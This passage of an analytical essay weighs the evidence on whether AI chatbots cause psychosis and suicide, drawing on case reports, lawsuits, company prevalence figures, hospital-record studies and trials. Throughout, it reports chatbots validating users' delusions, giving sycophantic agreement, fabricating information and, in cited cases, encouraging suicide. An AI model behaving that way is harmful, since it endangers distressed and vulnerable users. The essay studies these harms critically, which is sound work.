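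The bromide poisoning comes closest to this standard. According to Abesadze and colleagues, the patient was a 60-year-old man with no reported psychiatric history who had used sodium bromide as a substitute for salt. Bromide poisoning is a specific disorder that doctors can confirm with a blood test, so there is little doubt about what made him paranoid. But a chat log would be needed to show that the chatbot suggested the bromide.

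The contents of a delusion can sometimes be matched to the chat, though a delusion leaves no such chemical trace. Brooks's belief that he had broken the world's digital security consisted largely of material ChatGPT had supplied, rather like the triamterene stone. But Aronson and Hauben warn that a stone containing only a little triamterene may have formed for other reasons and picked up the drug later. Someone already becoming psychotic could similarly pick up a chatbot's phrases.

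Even a definitive anecdote doesn't give a rate. Aronson and Hauben say that researchers would still need separate data to measure the risk.

### When regulators acted on anecdotes

Thalidomide is the best-known case in which doctors' reports turned out to be right. Pregnant women took it for sickness and sleeplessness in the late 1950s and early 1960s. In 1961 doctors in Germany and Australia noticed babies with severely shortened limbs whose mothers had used the drug, and it soon came off the market in both countries. The doctors could recognise the pattern from relatively few cases because such defects were extremely rare. Suicide and psychosis are much more common, so a case of either in a chatbot user stands out less.

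Withdrawing drugs on the basis of case reports was common. *Post-marketing withdrawal of 462 medicinal products because of adverse drug reactions* (Onakpoya, Heneghan and Aronson, 2016) examined the best evidence available before each product was first withdrawn. For 330 of the 462 products (71%), that evidence was case reports. Randomised trials or systematic reviews supported only 33 withdrawals. The share based on case reports fell from 85% for drugs launched in the 1950s to 35% for those launched between 2000 and 2008, although the last group contains only 26 drugs.

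These figures show that responsible regulators don't always wait for controlled studies, but they don't show that the anecdotes were usually right. Onakpoya and colleagues reviewed only drugs that had been withdrawn, so their review leaves out every alarm that didn't lead to a withdrawal. A withdrawal also doesn't prove that the drug was harmful. Regulators often disagreed, and 179 of the products were withdrawn in only one country. The 71% may also slightly overstate the share of withdrawals based only on anecdotes, because the grading system groups some weak comparative studies with case reports.

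The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine shows how early reports can mislead. In 1998 *The Lancet* published an account of 12 children with bowel and developmental problems, and the parents of eight of them linked the start of the behavioural symptoms to the vaccine. Children receive the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism become noticeable, so many parents will see one follow the other even if they are unrelated. The children were also far from a random sample. Campaigners had directed some of the families to the researchers, and a lawyer preparing a case against the manufacturers was paying the lead author. The journal retracted the paper in 2010.

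Large comparisons later found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism. The Institute of Medicine's *Adverse Effects of Vaccines* (2012) gave the population studies, which found no association, its "high" rating and concluded that the evidence "favors rejection" of a causal link. The original research involved misconduct, but the parents made an honest mistake, and families looking back on a chatbot user's decline could make the same one. Lawyers and a support group have also brought many of the chatbot cases to public attention. Unlike a vaccine, though, a chatbot leaves a written record of what it did.

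### What a transcript adds

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how much that record can matter. One version of it is:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if a claim is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the claim is false. Evidence that is equally likely either way has a ratio of 1 and should not change anyone's confidence in the claim.

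Suppose an investigator wants to know whether a person who died by suicide would still be alive without a chatbot. All the numbers here are invented. Before learning anything about the person, she estimates a 2% chance that a chatbot made the difference, or odds of 1 to 49.

She then learns that the person had been using a chatbot. If a chatbot made the difference, the person must have used one, so the probability of use is 1. If not, the probability is the share of similar people who use chatbots anyway. If that share is one half, roughly the figure for American adults, the likelihood ratio is 1 ÷ 0.5 = 2. The odds double to 2 to 49, a probability of about 4%. A death after chatbot use can at most double the odds when half of similar people use chatbots, and it becomes weaker evidence as chatbots become more popular.

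Next she reads the transcript. The table gives two versions of what she might find, each starting from the 4%.

| What the transcript shows | Probability if the chatbot made the difference | Probability if it did not | Likelihood ratio | Updated chance that it made the difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The person raised suicide and the chatbot didn't discourage it | 30% | 10% | 3 | 11% |
| The chatbot raised suicide, unasked, and recommended it | 20% | 0.5% | 40 | 62% |

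The second transcript is much stronger evidence because a transcript like it would be very unusual if the chatbot had made no difference. Such transcripts don't need to be common among the people whom chatbots harmed, and in this example four out of five of those deaths involve some other failure.

The 0.5% is the weakest assumption. If chatbots recommended suicide unasked to 5% of the people who would have died anyway, the likelihood ratio would fall from 40 to 4 and the final probability from 62% to 14%. Nobody outside the companies can estimate this number well, because the public mostly sees the transcripts of people who came to harm. The companies could at least check how often such messages appear in the chats of distressed users who came to no harm.

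The published excerpts also rarely show who first raised the idea of suicide. Raine told ChatGPT that the thought of suicide calmed him, so his case doesn't match the second transcript. But ChatGPT's later replies go well beyond failing to discourage him, so his case probably falls between the two rows.

Hindsight tends to make the likelihood ratio look higher than it is. Sewell Setzer's death makes the chatbot's line "come home to me" sound sinister, but romantic role-play must contain thousands of similar lines that nobody has reason to remember.

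Selecting messages from a transcript has a similar effect. In a chat history as long as Brooks's, even a fairly safe chatbot may have written something terrible. If a lawyer searches all of it for the worst message, finding a terrible one is much less surprising than finding one on a page chosen at random. Readers could guard against both problems by deciding in advance what counts as a harmful reply, and by scoring the chats of harmed and unharmed users without knowing which are which.

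### The 185 reports

Researchers have begun to collect cases more systematically. In *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*, Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026) analysed accounts sent to the website of the Human Line, the support group Brooks works for, between August 2025 and February 2026. Of 237 responses, they removed those that were empty, duplicated or lacked enough detail, leaving 95 first-hand accounts and 90 from relatives, partners, friends and others.

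A pair of raters with clinical experience read each account, and a third person settled disagreements. They judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 of the 185 reports, and that the chatbot had validated the person's beliefs in 50 of those 102. Four accounts described a death by suicide. The raters agreed only moderately, giving the same answer about 71% of the time on delusions and 74% on validation (kappa was 0.52 for both). The accounts were short, and many didn't make clear how firmly the person had held the belief.

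The raters worked from people's descriptions of the chats, not the chats themselves. The form for relatives didn't ask whether the chatbot had agreed with the person, so some of the other 52 accounts may not mention agreement that occurred. The accounts therefore don't show that chatbots validate about half of all delusions.

Overall, 32% of the reports mention a previous psychiatric diagnosis, but this may understate how many of these people had one, because the form for relatives didn't ask about diagnoses. Among people describing their own experience, the figure was 55%. The researchers also suspected a first episode of mental illness in 45% of all reports, but this was one of the judgements on which their raters agreed least, with a kappa of 0.35.

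Only 86 reports gave a date for when the harm began, and most of those dates fell between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues note that in April OpenAI released its sycophantic update and let ChatGPT remember earlier chats, though they accept that the pattern may just reflect growing use. The timing of the website form may also explain the pattern, since the form opened in August and people are more likely to report recent experiences.

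Morrin and colleagues rightly call their findings "preliminary signal detection" and say that they show neither how common the harm is nor what caused it. Everyone in the sample already believed that a chatbot had done harm, and the researchers had no contact details to follow up and check the accounts. But 185 accounts with recurring features, such as a belief that the AI was conscious, are more than enough to justify a proper investigation. One author runs the Human Line, and two others have OpenAI funding for unrelated research, so these interests could bias the findings in either direction.

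### Counting the same people twice

The evidence looks larger than it is because many reports describe the same people. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 eligible news articles, which describe only 36 separate cases.

Their own summary makes the same error. It reports suicide as the outcome in 35 of 61 "cases", although there were only 36 cases. The 61 must be articles, so a death that six newspapers covered counts six times. This probably exaggerates the share of deaths, since a fatal case that leads to a lawsuit tends to attract more coverage than a stay in hospital. Of the 45 articles with information about legal action, 42 mentioned a lawsuit. Only 4 of the 71 articles explicitly offered another explanation for what had happened.

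Medical journals then repeat cases from the news. *AI driven psychosis and suicide are on the rise*, a news analysis by Stokel-Walker in the *BMJ*, retells the stories of Raine, Setzer, Soelberg and Brooks from press reports. This is fine as journalism, but reading about Brooks in both *The New York Times* and the *BMJ* gives a doctor evidence of only one case.

Abesadze and colleagues describe their review as an analysis of 35 "reported instances" or "clinical cases", but the 35 are publications. "Case 13" is the media review with its 36 cases, "Case 6" is the chat-log study of 19 people, and another is a survey of 1,004 Chinese students. Some are opinion articles that describe no patient. "Case 5" is a 56-year-old man whose details match Soelberg's, and he may also be among the 36 media cases. Readers therefore can't work out from this list how many people were harmed.

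Research samples overlap as well. The Human Line supplied the 185 reports and some of the participants in the chat-log study. Two later studies, *DelusionEval* and the one on who was leading whom, reused largely the same logs. The three log studies are useful, but they can't confirm one another as studies of three separate groups of patients would. Because the 185 reports are anonymous, outsiders can't check how many of the people in them also appear in the logs or the lawsuits.

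Researchers can also use reported cases to build tests of chatbots. *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions* (2025) bases its scenarios on 18 real cases in which, according to the paper, chatbots "demonstrably contributed" to severe outcomes. GPT-5 labelled what the chatbot had done in each case and what harm had followed. If a chatbot fails the test, that is evidence about that chatbot, but not further evidence that chatbots harmed the people in the original 18 cases, because the test assumes they did.

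### Bradford Hill on cause and action

Austin Bradford Hill, a British statistician who helped to establish that smoking causes lung cancer, proposed nine things to examine when judging whether a pattern reflects a cause. His 1965 lecture, *The Environment and Disease*, listed them: the strength of an association, its consistency, specificity and timing, whether more exposure brings more harm, whether the cause is plausible, whether it fits other knowledge, experimental evidence, and analogy with known causes. He said that none of the nine was indispensable and that none could settle the matter. UMC uses them to assess groups of case reports. *The missed lessons of Sir Austin Bradford Hill* criticizes teachers for presenting the list as a checklist, which Hill never intended.

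The chatbot cases do best on plausibility. Transcripts and tests have shown chatbots endorsing delusions, and it is easy to see how that could make someone worse. The cases do badly on strength, because measuring it requires comparing rates. Smokers, for example, died of lung cancer at nine to ten times the rate of non-smokers, and case reports alone cannot produce such a figure.

Consistency is harder to judge. Hill gave most weight to similar results from different methods, because repeating a flawed study repeats the flaw. He described a study that asks people having surgery for a stomach ulcer about recent crises at home and compares them with hernia patients. A man whose wife has just left him must still go to hospital with a perforated ulcer, but he may put off having a hernia repaired. The ulcer patients will therefore seem to have had more crises, and repeating the study won't correct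 this. Collecting more accounts from people who blame a chatbot has a similar flaw.

Doctors who see such patients in ordinary practice are a more independent source. In *Technological folie à deux* (2026), Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues report that two of them have seen similar dynamics in British clinics among people with emerging psychosis and mania. They still consider it difficult to infer a cause from anecdotal reports. One of the two doctors works for Microsoft's AI division, which makes it less likely that he is exaggerating the danger.

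Hill thought the decisive question was whether changing the suspected cause would change how often the harm occurs. Chatbot companies can test this because they often change their products. If they had counted crises among their users in the same way before and after each major update, a fall after a model became less sycophantic would be better evidence of causation than another hundred case reports.

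Hill thought people could act before they were certain, and that the evidence they needed should depend on how much harm a mistake would do. Relatively slight evidence might justify restricting a drug for morning sickness, since "the good lady and the pharmaceutical industry will doubtless survive". Fair evidence might be enough to replace an industrial oil that probably causes cancer. But he wanted very strong evidence before making people give up cigarettes or fatty food they enjoyed.

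By this standard, case reports may already be enough to justify banning chatbots from claiming to be human, because few people would lose much if the fear proved mistaken. They are a much weaker basis for banning teenagers from using chatbots at all. A rule that makes chatbots end any conversation about suicide is harder to judge, because it would cost companies little but might harm a user who has told nobody else.

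## How common is the harm, and how often do chatbots help?

A rule that makes chatbots end any conversation about suicide would protect some users and cut others off from help, and case reports can't show which group is larger. To find out, researchers would have to count how many people use chatbots, how many get worse and how many get better, and estimate what would have happened to them without chatbots. Companies and researchers have published some of this data since 2025, but most of the figures measure different things.

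### Suicides to expect by coincidence

Some ChatGPT users would die by suicide even if the product had no effect on anybody. OpenAI's *DevDay 2026 Recap* (2026) gives the number of weekly users as 1.2 billion. The World Health Organization estimates that about 727,000 people died by suicide in 2021, or roughly 9 in every 100,000 people alive. If ChatGPT's users die at that rate:

1,200,000,000 × 9 ÷ 100,000 = 108,000 suicides a year

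This is about 2,100 people a week. A weekly user opens ChatGPT at least once in seven days, so most of these people would have used it shortly before they died.

The calculation assumes that 1.2 billion weekly users means 1.2 billion separate people who use ChatGPT all year, although some have two accounts and others start or stop during the year. It also assumes that users resemble the rest of the world, which they probably don't. Young children rarely die by suicide and seldom use ChatGPT, so leaving them out would raise the expected number of deaths. Suicide rates also vary a lot between countries. The American rate is well above the world's, but it would be a poor substitute because OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that more than half of active adult users mainly use a language other than English. A rate of 5 per 100,000 would give 60,000 deaths a year, and 15 per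 100,000 would give 180,000.

On any of these figures, a newspaper could report a different ChatGPT user's suicide every day of the year even if ChatGPT had contributed to none of them, so the number of such stories is almost no evidence that ChatGPT contributes to suicides.

The calculation is not evidence in ChatGPT's favour either. If ChatGPT caused 1,000 extra suicides a year, the total would rise from 108,000 to 109,000. Nobody could detect that increase, or an equal decrease if a chatbot prevented 1,000 suicides, because the estimate is uncertain by tens of thousands. The calculation also covers only the deaths, not the content of the chats. Coincidence can explain why a man who died had been using ChatGPT, but not why it told Zane Shamblin to "rest easy" after he had announced his suicide.

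### What the companies have counted

Companies can see what users write, so they can at least count the people who express distress. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gave the first such figures for ChatGPT. Anthropic's figures came from *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025.

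| Company | What it counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weekly users whose chats include explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | 0.07% |
| OpenAI | Weekly users who may be unusually attached to ChatGPT | 0.15% |
| Anthropic | Conversations with a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in acute crisis | About 0.33% |
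| Anthropic | Conversations with severe potential to distort the user's beliefs | 0.076% |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which the user seems to have adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% |
| Anthropic | Conversations in which the user seems to have acted against their own values | 0.018% |

The companies' figures aren't comparable, since OpenAI counts people in its top three rows and Anthropic counts conversations. Someone who talks to Claude about a crisis ten times in a week could add ten conversations to Anthropic's total, but someone who did the same with ChatGPT would be counted once in OpenAI's.

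ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users when OpenAI published its percentages. Around 1.2 million people a week (0.15%) showed signs of suicidal planning, and about 560,000 (0.07%) showed signs of psychosis or mania. If the percentages have stayed the same, the numbers today would be 1.8 million and 840,000. The percentages may well have changed, but OpenAI gave no new ones in its February 2026 public update on its mental health work.

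These numbers count people who told ChatGPT something alarming, whether or not it harmed them. The 0.15% would include a woman who describes her suicidal plans and then calls the helpline number ChatGPT gives her, as well as a man whom ChatGPT talks out of telling his family. Many of these users were presumably in trouble before they opened the app. The count also leaves out anyone who comes to harm without mentioning distress, as Thongbue Wongbandue did when he hurried to meet a chatbot he thought was a woman.

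These shares also aren't enough to tell whether ChatGPT users are unusually troubled. That would take a survey of similar people who don't use it, covering the same week and using the same definition of suicidal planning. A weekly share can't be converted into a yearly one without knowing whether the same people show these signs each week. If they do, the yearly share is also 0.15%, but if different people do, it could be several per cent.

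Even if all 2,100 users expected to die by suicide in an average week were among the 1.8 million who showed explicit signs to ChatGPT that week, more than 800 people in that group would survive the week for each one who died. So the signs identify a group at higher risk but are little help in predicting which of its members will die.

OpenAI also warns that its detection system flags some people wrongly, and that this matters more when what it looks for is rare. Suppose 700 in every million users show signs of psychosis or mania, and a system catches 90% of them, or 630 people. If it also wrongly flags one in a thousand of the other users, it adds 999 more, so most of the people it flags don't show these signs. A company that reported the raw count would announce a rate of 0.16% when the true rate was 0.07%. These error rates are invented, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't give the real ones.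 OpenAI also says that the three groups overlap, so adding up the shares would count some people twice.

The most useful figure for judging harm would be how often ChatGPT gives these users a bad reply. OpenAI estimated that an update to GPT-5 had cut the rate of replies falling short of its standards by 65% in conversations about suicide and by about 80% in those showing emotional reliance. But it did not publish the rates themselves. A 65% reduction could be a fall from 10% to 3.5% or from 1% to 0.35%, and the first would leave ten times as many bad replies.

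In OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations, the updated model met the company's standards on suicide 91% of the time, compared with 77% for the previous version. The company says these rates don't represent ordinary use, so multiplying the remaining 9% by a million people would not show how many receive bad replies. The clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so what counts as a bad reply is also partly a matter of opinion.

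### Anthropic's attempt to get closer to harm

Unlike OpenAI, Sharma and colleagues graded what the chatbot did as well as what the user said. They looked for conversations that might lead someone to form false beliefs, make moral judgements that weren't really their own, or act in ways they would regret. One Claude model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger one graded the risk in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe.

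In the severe cases of "reality distortion potential", about 1,100 of the 1.5 million conversations (0.076%), Claude confirmed a delusion or gave the user fabricated information. Because the figure includes fabrications, which might have harmed nobody, it is not a count of delusions. Some of the cases were still as bad as any in the lawsuits. In one group of long conversations, Claude treated technical glitches and coincidences as proof that relatives, colleagues or intelligence services were persecuting the user, and it rarely or inconsistently suggested professional help. Users mostly brought the false belief themselves and then built on Claude's agreement. Under the categories used for the individual cases, this is mainly agreement with a harmful belief, though some of it counts as steering because of the escalation.

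The researchers also looked for signs of actual harm. Some users said they had acted on a conspiracy theory that Claude had endorsed. Others had sent a personal message that Claude wrote for them and later told it that the message hadn't sounded like them. Signs that a user had adopted a false belief appeared in 0.048% of conversations, or about 720, and signs of a regretted or inauthentic action appeared in 0.018%, or about 270. These two figures are the closest to a rate of harm that either company has published.

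Sharma and colleagues think the true rates are probably higher, because people who regret taking a chatbot's advice may never return to say so. That is reasonable, but grading errors could also mean the true rates are lower. The researchers report that Claude's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time. That is a lenient test on a four-level scale, since it counts "moderate" and "severe" as agreement. And a user who adopts a conspiracy theory with Claude's help might have adopted it without Claude, for example from a video.

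The rate also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for one of the three problems, as did roughly 5% of those about health and wellness. The rate was below 1% for software development, which made up about 40% of all use. A company can therefore lower its overall rate just by attracting more programmers. For a lawmaker worried about vulnerable users, the rate among personal conversations is much more relevant than the overall rate.

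The study also found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for distortion. High ratings, such as those in RAND's survey, are therefore weak evidence of benefit. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with this potential seemed to grow between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Anthropic released new models that month, but different people may also have started rating conversations, or users may have come to trust Claude with more personal matters.

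Despite its limits, this study avoids the worst problem with the 185 accounts sent to the Human Line, because it drew on ordinary conversations whether or not anybody had complained. But only Anthropic can repeat the study, and it looked at each conversation separately. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on how to assess chatbot safety, argues that a minority of users drift into delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks. It also lists harms that may never make a conversation look unsafe, such as lost sleep and withdrawal from other people. Assessing conversations one at a time will miss much of this.

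### What psychiatric records show

The best-known search of hospital records for mentions of chatbots comes from Denmark, and *AI and mental health* (Petrova, 2026) describes its method. Sidse Godske Olsen, Christian Jon Reinecke-Tellefsen and Søren Dinesen Østergaard searched more than ten million clinical notes for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 misspellings supplied by ChatGPT. The notes covered nearly 54,000 patients whom the psychiatric services of the Central Denmark Region had treated between September 2022 and June 2025.

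The search found 181 notes about 126 patients. Two researchers read the notes independently and settled their disagreements by discussion. They judged that 38 patients had used a chatbot in a way that might have harmed their mental health. The most common problem was delusions (11 patients), followed by suicidal thoughts or self-harm (six) and eating disorders (five). Some of those with eating disorders had used a chatbot to count calories.

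The 38 patients are about 0.07% of the total, or 7 in 10,000. (This matches OpenAI's figure for psychosis or mania only by coincidence.) But most of the 54,000 may never have used a chatbot, and nobody recorded how many had. If 5% had, the 38 would be 1.4% of the users, and if half had, 0.14%. Other research doesn't narrow this down much. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues*, a study of people seeking psychotherapy at a German hospital, cites estimates that 25% to 50% of people use chatbots for their mental health, but those estimates come from the general public or from people who already use chatbots, and figures for patients are largely missing.

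The count of 38 patients is just as uncertain as the number of users. Danish clinicians didn't routinely ask about chatbots, so the search found only patients who happened to mention one to a clinician who wrote it down. Østergaard calls the cases "the tip of the iceberg". He is probably right that many went unrecorded, but the unrecorded cases would also include patients whom a chatbot had helped. The researchers also counted some patients because they had asked a chatbot about ways to harm themselves. A note may record the question without the answer, in which case it doesn't show whether the chatbot refused and offered a helpline.

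The same notes described 32 patients who used chatbots in apparently constructive ways, such as learning about their illness, talking through problems or easing loneliness, and 20 who used them for practical tasks. The similar counts for harm (38) and constructive use (32) don't show that the two are about equally common, because psychiatrists write notes to record what is going wrong, and patients may see no reason to mention a comforting chat.

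Aarhus University's *New research* reports that notes mentioning possibly harmful use became clearly more common over the period. Some increase was almost inevitable, because ChatGPT launched only in November 2022. The rise would be more informative if the researchers could compare it with the growth in patients' use of chatbots. Østergaard nonetheless says that "we now know enough" to call chatbots risky for people with a severe mental illness such as schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. This seems sensible as advice to patients, because they lose little by being cautious and the reports fit how chatbots behave in transcripts, but the study doesn't show how large the risk is.

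In October 2026, *JAMA Psychiatry* published *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*. Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) reviewed records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee to estimate how common "AI psychosis" was among patients and what part chatbots played in their episodes. They knew of only one earlier published analysis of its occurrence, the Danish one. A second hospital system matters because a finding from one region might reflect local note-taking habits. But searching old hospital records still misses people who never reached a hospital and anything clinicians didn't think worth writing down.

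In *Psychosis Risk and Generative Artificial Intelligence Use Frequency, Motivations, and Delusion-Like Experiences*, Buck and Maheux (2026) surveyed people to learn whether those at higher risk of psychosis use generative AI more often, why they use it, and whether their chats touch on possible delusions. Because the survey covered only one point in time, it can't show whether heavy use leads to symptoms or the other way round.

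### What controlled trials have found

A randomised trial deals with this problem by assigning people to treatments at random. If the groups are large enough, they will be similar in other ways, so a later difference between them is probably due to the treatment.

In the best-known trial of a general-purpose chatbot, the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI asked nearly 1,000 people to use ChatGPT every day for four weeks. The researchers randomly assigned people to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, impersonal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) introduced the results together with a separate analysis of real ChatGPT use.

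People who had personal conversations ended up slightly lonelier than those who could talk about anything, but they tended to be less dependent on ChatGPT. Voice conversations seemed better than text at first, but this advantage shrank among people who used them a lot. Across all the groups, people who spent more time with ChatGPT each day were lonelier, more dependent and less sociable.

The researchers randomised the voice and the topic but let people decide how long to talk, so that last result may simply reflect lonely people talking for longer. Press accounts often wrongly report that the trial showed ChatGPT makes people lonely. The trial also had no group that went without a chatbot, so it compared ways of using ChatGPT but didn't test whether using it was better or worse than not using it.

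The evidence of benefit comes mostly from chatbots built for treatment. Researchers at Dartmouth College developed one called Therabot and trained it on conversations written with the help of clinicians. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder. About half used Therabot for four weeks, and the others went on a waiting list. Among Therabot users, symptoms of depression fell by an average of 51% and symptoms of anxiety by 31%. Both improved more than they did among people on the waiting list.

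The Therabot trial is much better evidence than a satisfied user's account, because the waiting list shows roughly what would have happened without the chatbot. But it probably still overstates the benefit. People on a waiting list know they are getting nothing, and some may put off other help because they expect treatment later. Researchers also monitored Therabot users' messages and were ready to step in if someone was in danger, which nobody did for Adam Raine. And the trial excluded people who were actively suicidal, manic or psychotic. It therefore gives good reason to think that a carefully built and supervised chatbot can ease depression and anxiety over a month, but almost no evidence about how ChatGPT affects the people in the lawsuits.

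Older products have a similar record. *The AWARE Framework for Assessing Patients' Use of AI*, a guide for clinicians, reports that evaluations of the therapy chatbots Woebot and Wysa suggest benefits for depression and anxiety, but calls the evidence preliminary and says much of it comes from feasibility and observational studies. Woebot's replies were largely scripted in advance. It couldn't make up a conspiracy theory or follow a user into an unexpected subject, so its results can't be applied to a general-purpose chatbot.

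The trials therefore conflict less than they seem to. Those that found clear benefits tested specialised products on people with common, mostly moderate conditions, while those that raise concerns tested general-purpose models on members of the public. The latter include the experiments in which flattering replies made people more stubborn in a quarrel. No trial has randomly assigned people at risk of psychosis or suicide to use ordinary ChatGPT, and an ethics committee would have good reasons to reject one.

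### People who credit a chatbot with saving them

Some users say a chatbot is the reason they are alive. For *Loneliness and suicide mitigation for students using GPT3-enabled chatbots* (2024), Maples, Cerit and colleagues surveyed 1,006 students who used the companion chatbot Replika. Thirty of them, or 3%, reported that it had halted their suicidal thoughts.

These reports are anecdotal evidence, like a family's account of a death, and deserve the same respect and the same doubts. The students had chosen Replika and stayed with it, so the survey left out anyone who had tried it, felt worse and deleted it. The Human Line's sample has the opposite bias. Applying the 3% to ChatGPT's users would imply that it had relieved 36 million people of suicidal thoughts. That figure isn't credible, and neither is an estimate scaled up from the Human Line's cases.

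Reports that a chatbot helped also don't show what would have happened without it. Suicidal crises often pass within hours or days, and people tend to look for help when they feel worst, so many would have felt better soon afterwards whatever they did. Even if a chatbot does end someone's suicidal thoughts, it hasn't necessarily prevented a death, because most people who have such thoughts don't go on to kill themselves.

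Most of the 30 students' cases would rate "possible" on the drug-safety scale, as Raine's does. Transcripts could raise some of those ratings. If a student wrote that he was about to act, the chatbot persuaded him to call his sister, and she confirmed that she had driven over and found him in danger, it would be hard to deny that the chatbot had helped. If he only wrote that he felt low and was more cheerful the next morning, the chat would prove very little.

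News coverage will tend to undercount the people whom chatbots helped, because harm is more likely to become public. A bereaved family can sue, which leads to press coverage, the release of the excerpts their lawyers find most damning, and perhaps eventually a verdict. A student who changed his mind after talking to a chatbot has nobody to sue and may not want anyone to know. Companies could correct the undercount by publishing such conversations with the users' consent, though they would choose the most flattering ones.

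### What it would take to find the net effect

Suicide is the outcome that matters most and the hardest to study, because it is rare. A standard formula gives the number of people a trial needs in each of two groups:

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

Here p₁ and p₂ are the risks of suicide in the two groups during the trial. The 7.85 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real difference while keeping the risk of a false alarm at 5%. The table applies the formula to a one-year trial. The high-risk group is invented, but psychiatric patients who have just left hospital can face a risk roughly this high.

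| Suicides per 100,000 people a year | Effect to detect | People needed in each group |
|---|---|---|
| 9 (general population) | A rise of 10% | About 18 million |
| 9 (general population) | A doubling | About 260,000 |
| 500 (high-risk group) | A rise of 10% | About 330,000 |
| 500 (high-risk group) | A doubling | About 4,700 |

An academic team could not recruit 36 million people, but that is only 3% of ChatGPT's weekly users. OpenAI already tests updates on some users before releasing them to everyone. If it randomly chose who got a new safeguard first, independent researchers could test the safeguard fairly by comparing those users with the rest. This would be easier to defend ethically than giving people a chatbot known to feed delusions, because one group would keep the current product and the other would get one the company believed was safer.

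OpenAI doesn't know which of its users have died. To find out, someone would have to link accounts to death records or hospital admissions, with users' consent and without handing their chats to the state. A public health service that treats a whole region, such as Central Denmark's, already has the health records, and a chatbot company has the usage records. Linking them would also solve the main problem with the Danish study, which is that it relied on what psychiatrists happened to write down. Researchers would know which patients used a chatbot, how much they used it and which version.

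Comparing two versions of ChatGPT can't show whether people would be better off without a chatbot. To test this, researchers could pay a random half of a group of volunteers to stop using chatbots for a month, as economists have done with Facebook. The study would be too short and too small to measure effects on suicide, but it might be enough to measure effects on sleep, loneliness, contact with friends and whether people keep taking their medication. Several reported cases suggest that changes in these are early signs of trouble.

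Researchers broadly agree that studies have to follow people over time. Shah and Morrin say that only long-term studies of whole populations can show how often such harm occurs. Østergaard wants case reports from clinics, which Aarhus University's *Professor sees urgent need for research on AI chatbots* describes as the first of three lines of research. According to Petrova, he also recommends detailed patient interviews and controlled experiments on how a chatbot's behaviour changes patients' symptoms.

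A study of the net effect would also have to report results separately for different kinds of users. Suppose a chatbot eased mild anxiety in a million people and worsened psychosis in 2,000. Its average effect would look excellent, and so would the results of any trial that excluded people with psychosis, as Therabot's did.

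## What is the case for acting before the harm is proven?

A study that could measure chatbots' net effect would take years and need the companies' cooperation. Proactive regulation means adopting binding rules before anyone has established the size or cause of a harm. Many of its supporters admit that the evidence is incomplete, but they argue that waiting for more evidence is also a decision, and that users are harmed by it.

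### Why the evidence comes late

Teenagers may die while researchers are still gathering evidence, whereas a legislature can later repeal a rule that proves useless. JCOTS, the commission that advises Virginia's legislature, therefore weighs the risk of leaving observed harms alone against the risk of imposing untested remedies. It cites advice to the British government on children and social media, which argued that extreme harm to some children justified a response even though the average effect looked small. The advice noted that documented harm to individuals had been enough to change the rules for other unsafe products, as it was for many withdrawn drugs.

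This is a strong argument where deaths are concerned, but a rule that cuts suicidal users off from help could also do permanent harm.

Researchers also gather evidence more slowly than companies release products, which JCOTS calls the "pacing problem". OpenAI released its sycophantic update to GPT-4o and withdrew it within days, and no outside researcher could have run a trial in that time. Companies also hold most of the data, including records of how often their chatbots give bad replies to people in distress.

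Orben and Matias (2025), in *Fixing the science of digital technology harms*, an article in *Science*, argue that science can no longer keep up with digital products. Amy Orben is a psychologist at Cambridge, and J. Nathan Matias runs a laboratory at Cornell that studies technology and the public. The University of Cambridge summarises the cycle they describe:

1. Companies put too little money into safety research and leave it to universities and charities, which lack funds and data.
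2. Those researchers can't produce good causal evidence in time.
3. Without that evidence, governments struggle to regulate.
4. Companies that face no regulation have even less reason to pay for research.

Molly Russell, a British 14-year-old, died in 2017. A London coroner later named depression and "the negative effects of online content" as the causes. According to Consumer Reports' *Bad If True*, technology companies took years to give the coroner's court data about her last months. The coroner was investigating one child and needed no comparison group, so the difficulty of the science did not cause the delay.

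Orben and Matias propose a standard called "minimum viable evidence". A panel would decide how much evidence of harm is needed before anyone starts testing remedies. It might consist of affected people, members of the public or a "science court" of experts who make rapid assessments. If a company obstructed independent research and kept its own safety tests secret, the panel would ask for less evidence. Researchers would test remedies while still studying the harm, which could also help them find its cause.

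Orben and Matias want a lower threshold for testing a remedy, not for imposing one on everybody. A trial of a new crisis protocol might show that it puts distressed users off, and a legislature would want to know that before making the protocol compulsory.

The provision about secrecy makes more sense as an incentive than as a way of weighing evidence. A company that withholds data may be hiding harm, but it may also be protecting its users' privacy or following its lawyers' advice. If safe companies are almost as secretive as dangerous ones, secrecy is very weak evidence of danger. The provision would still stop a company from benefiting from ignorance it had helped create.

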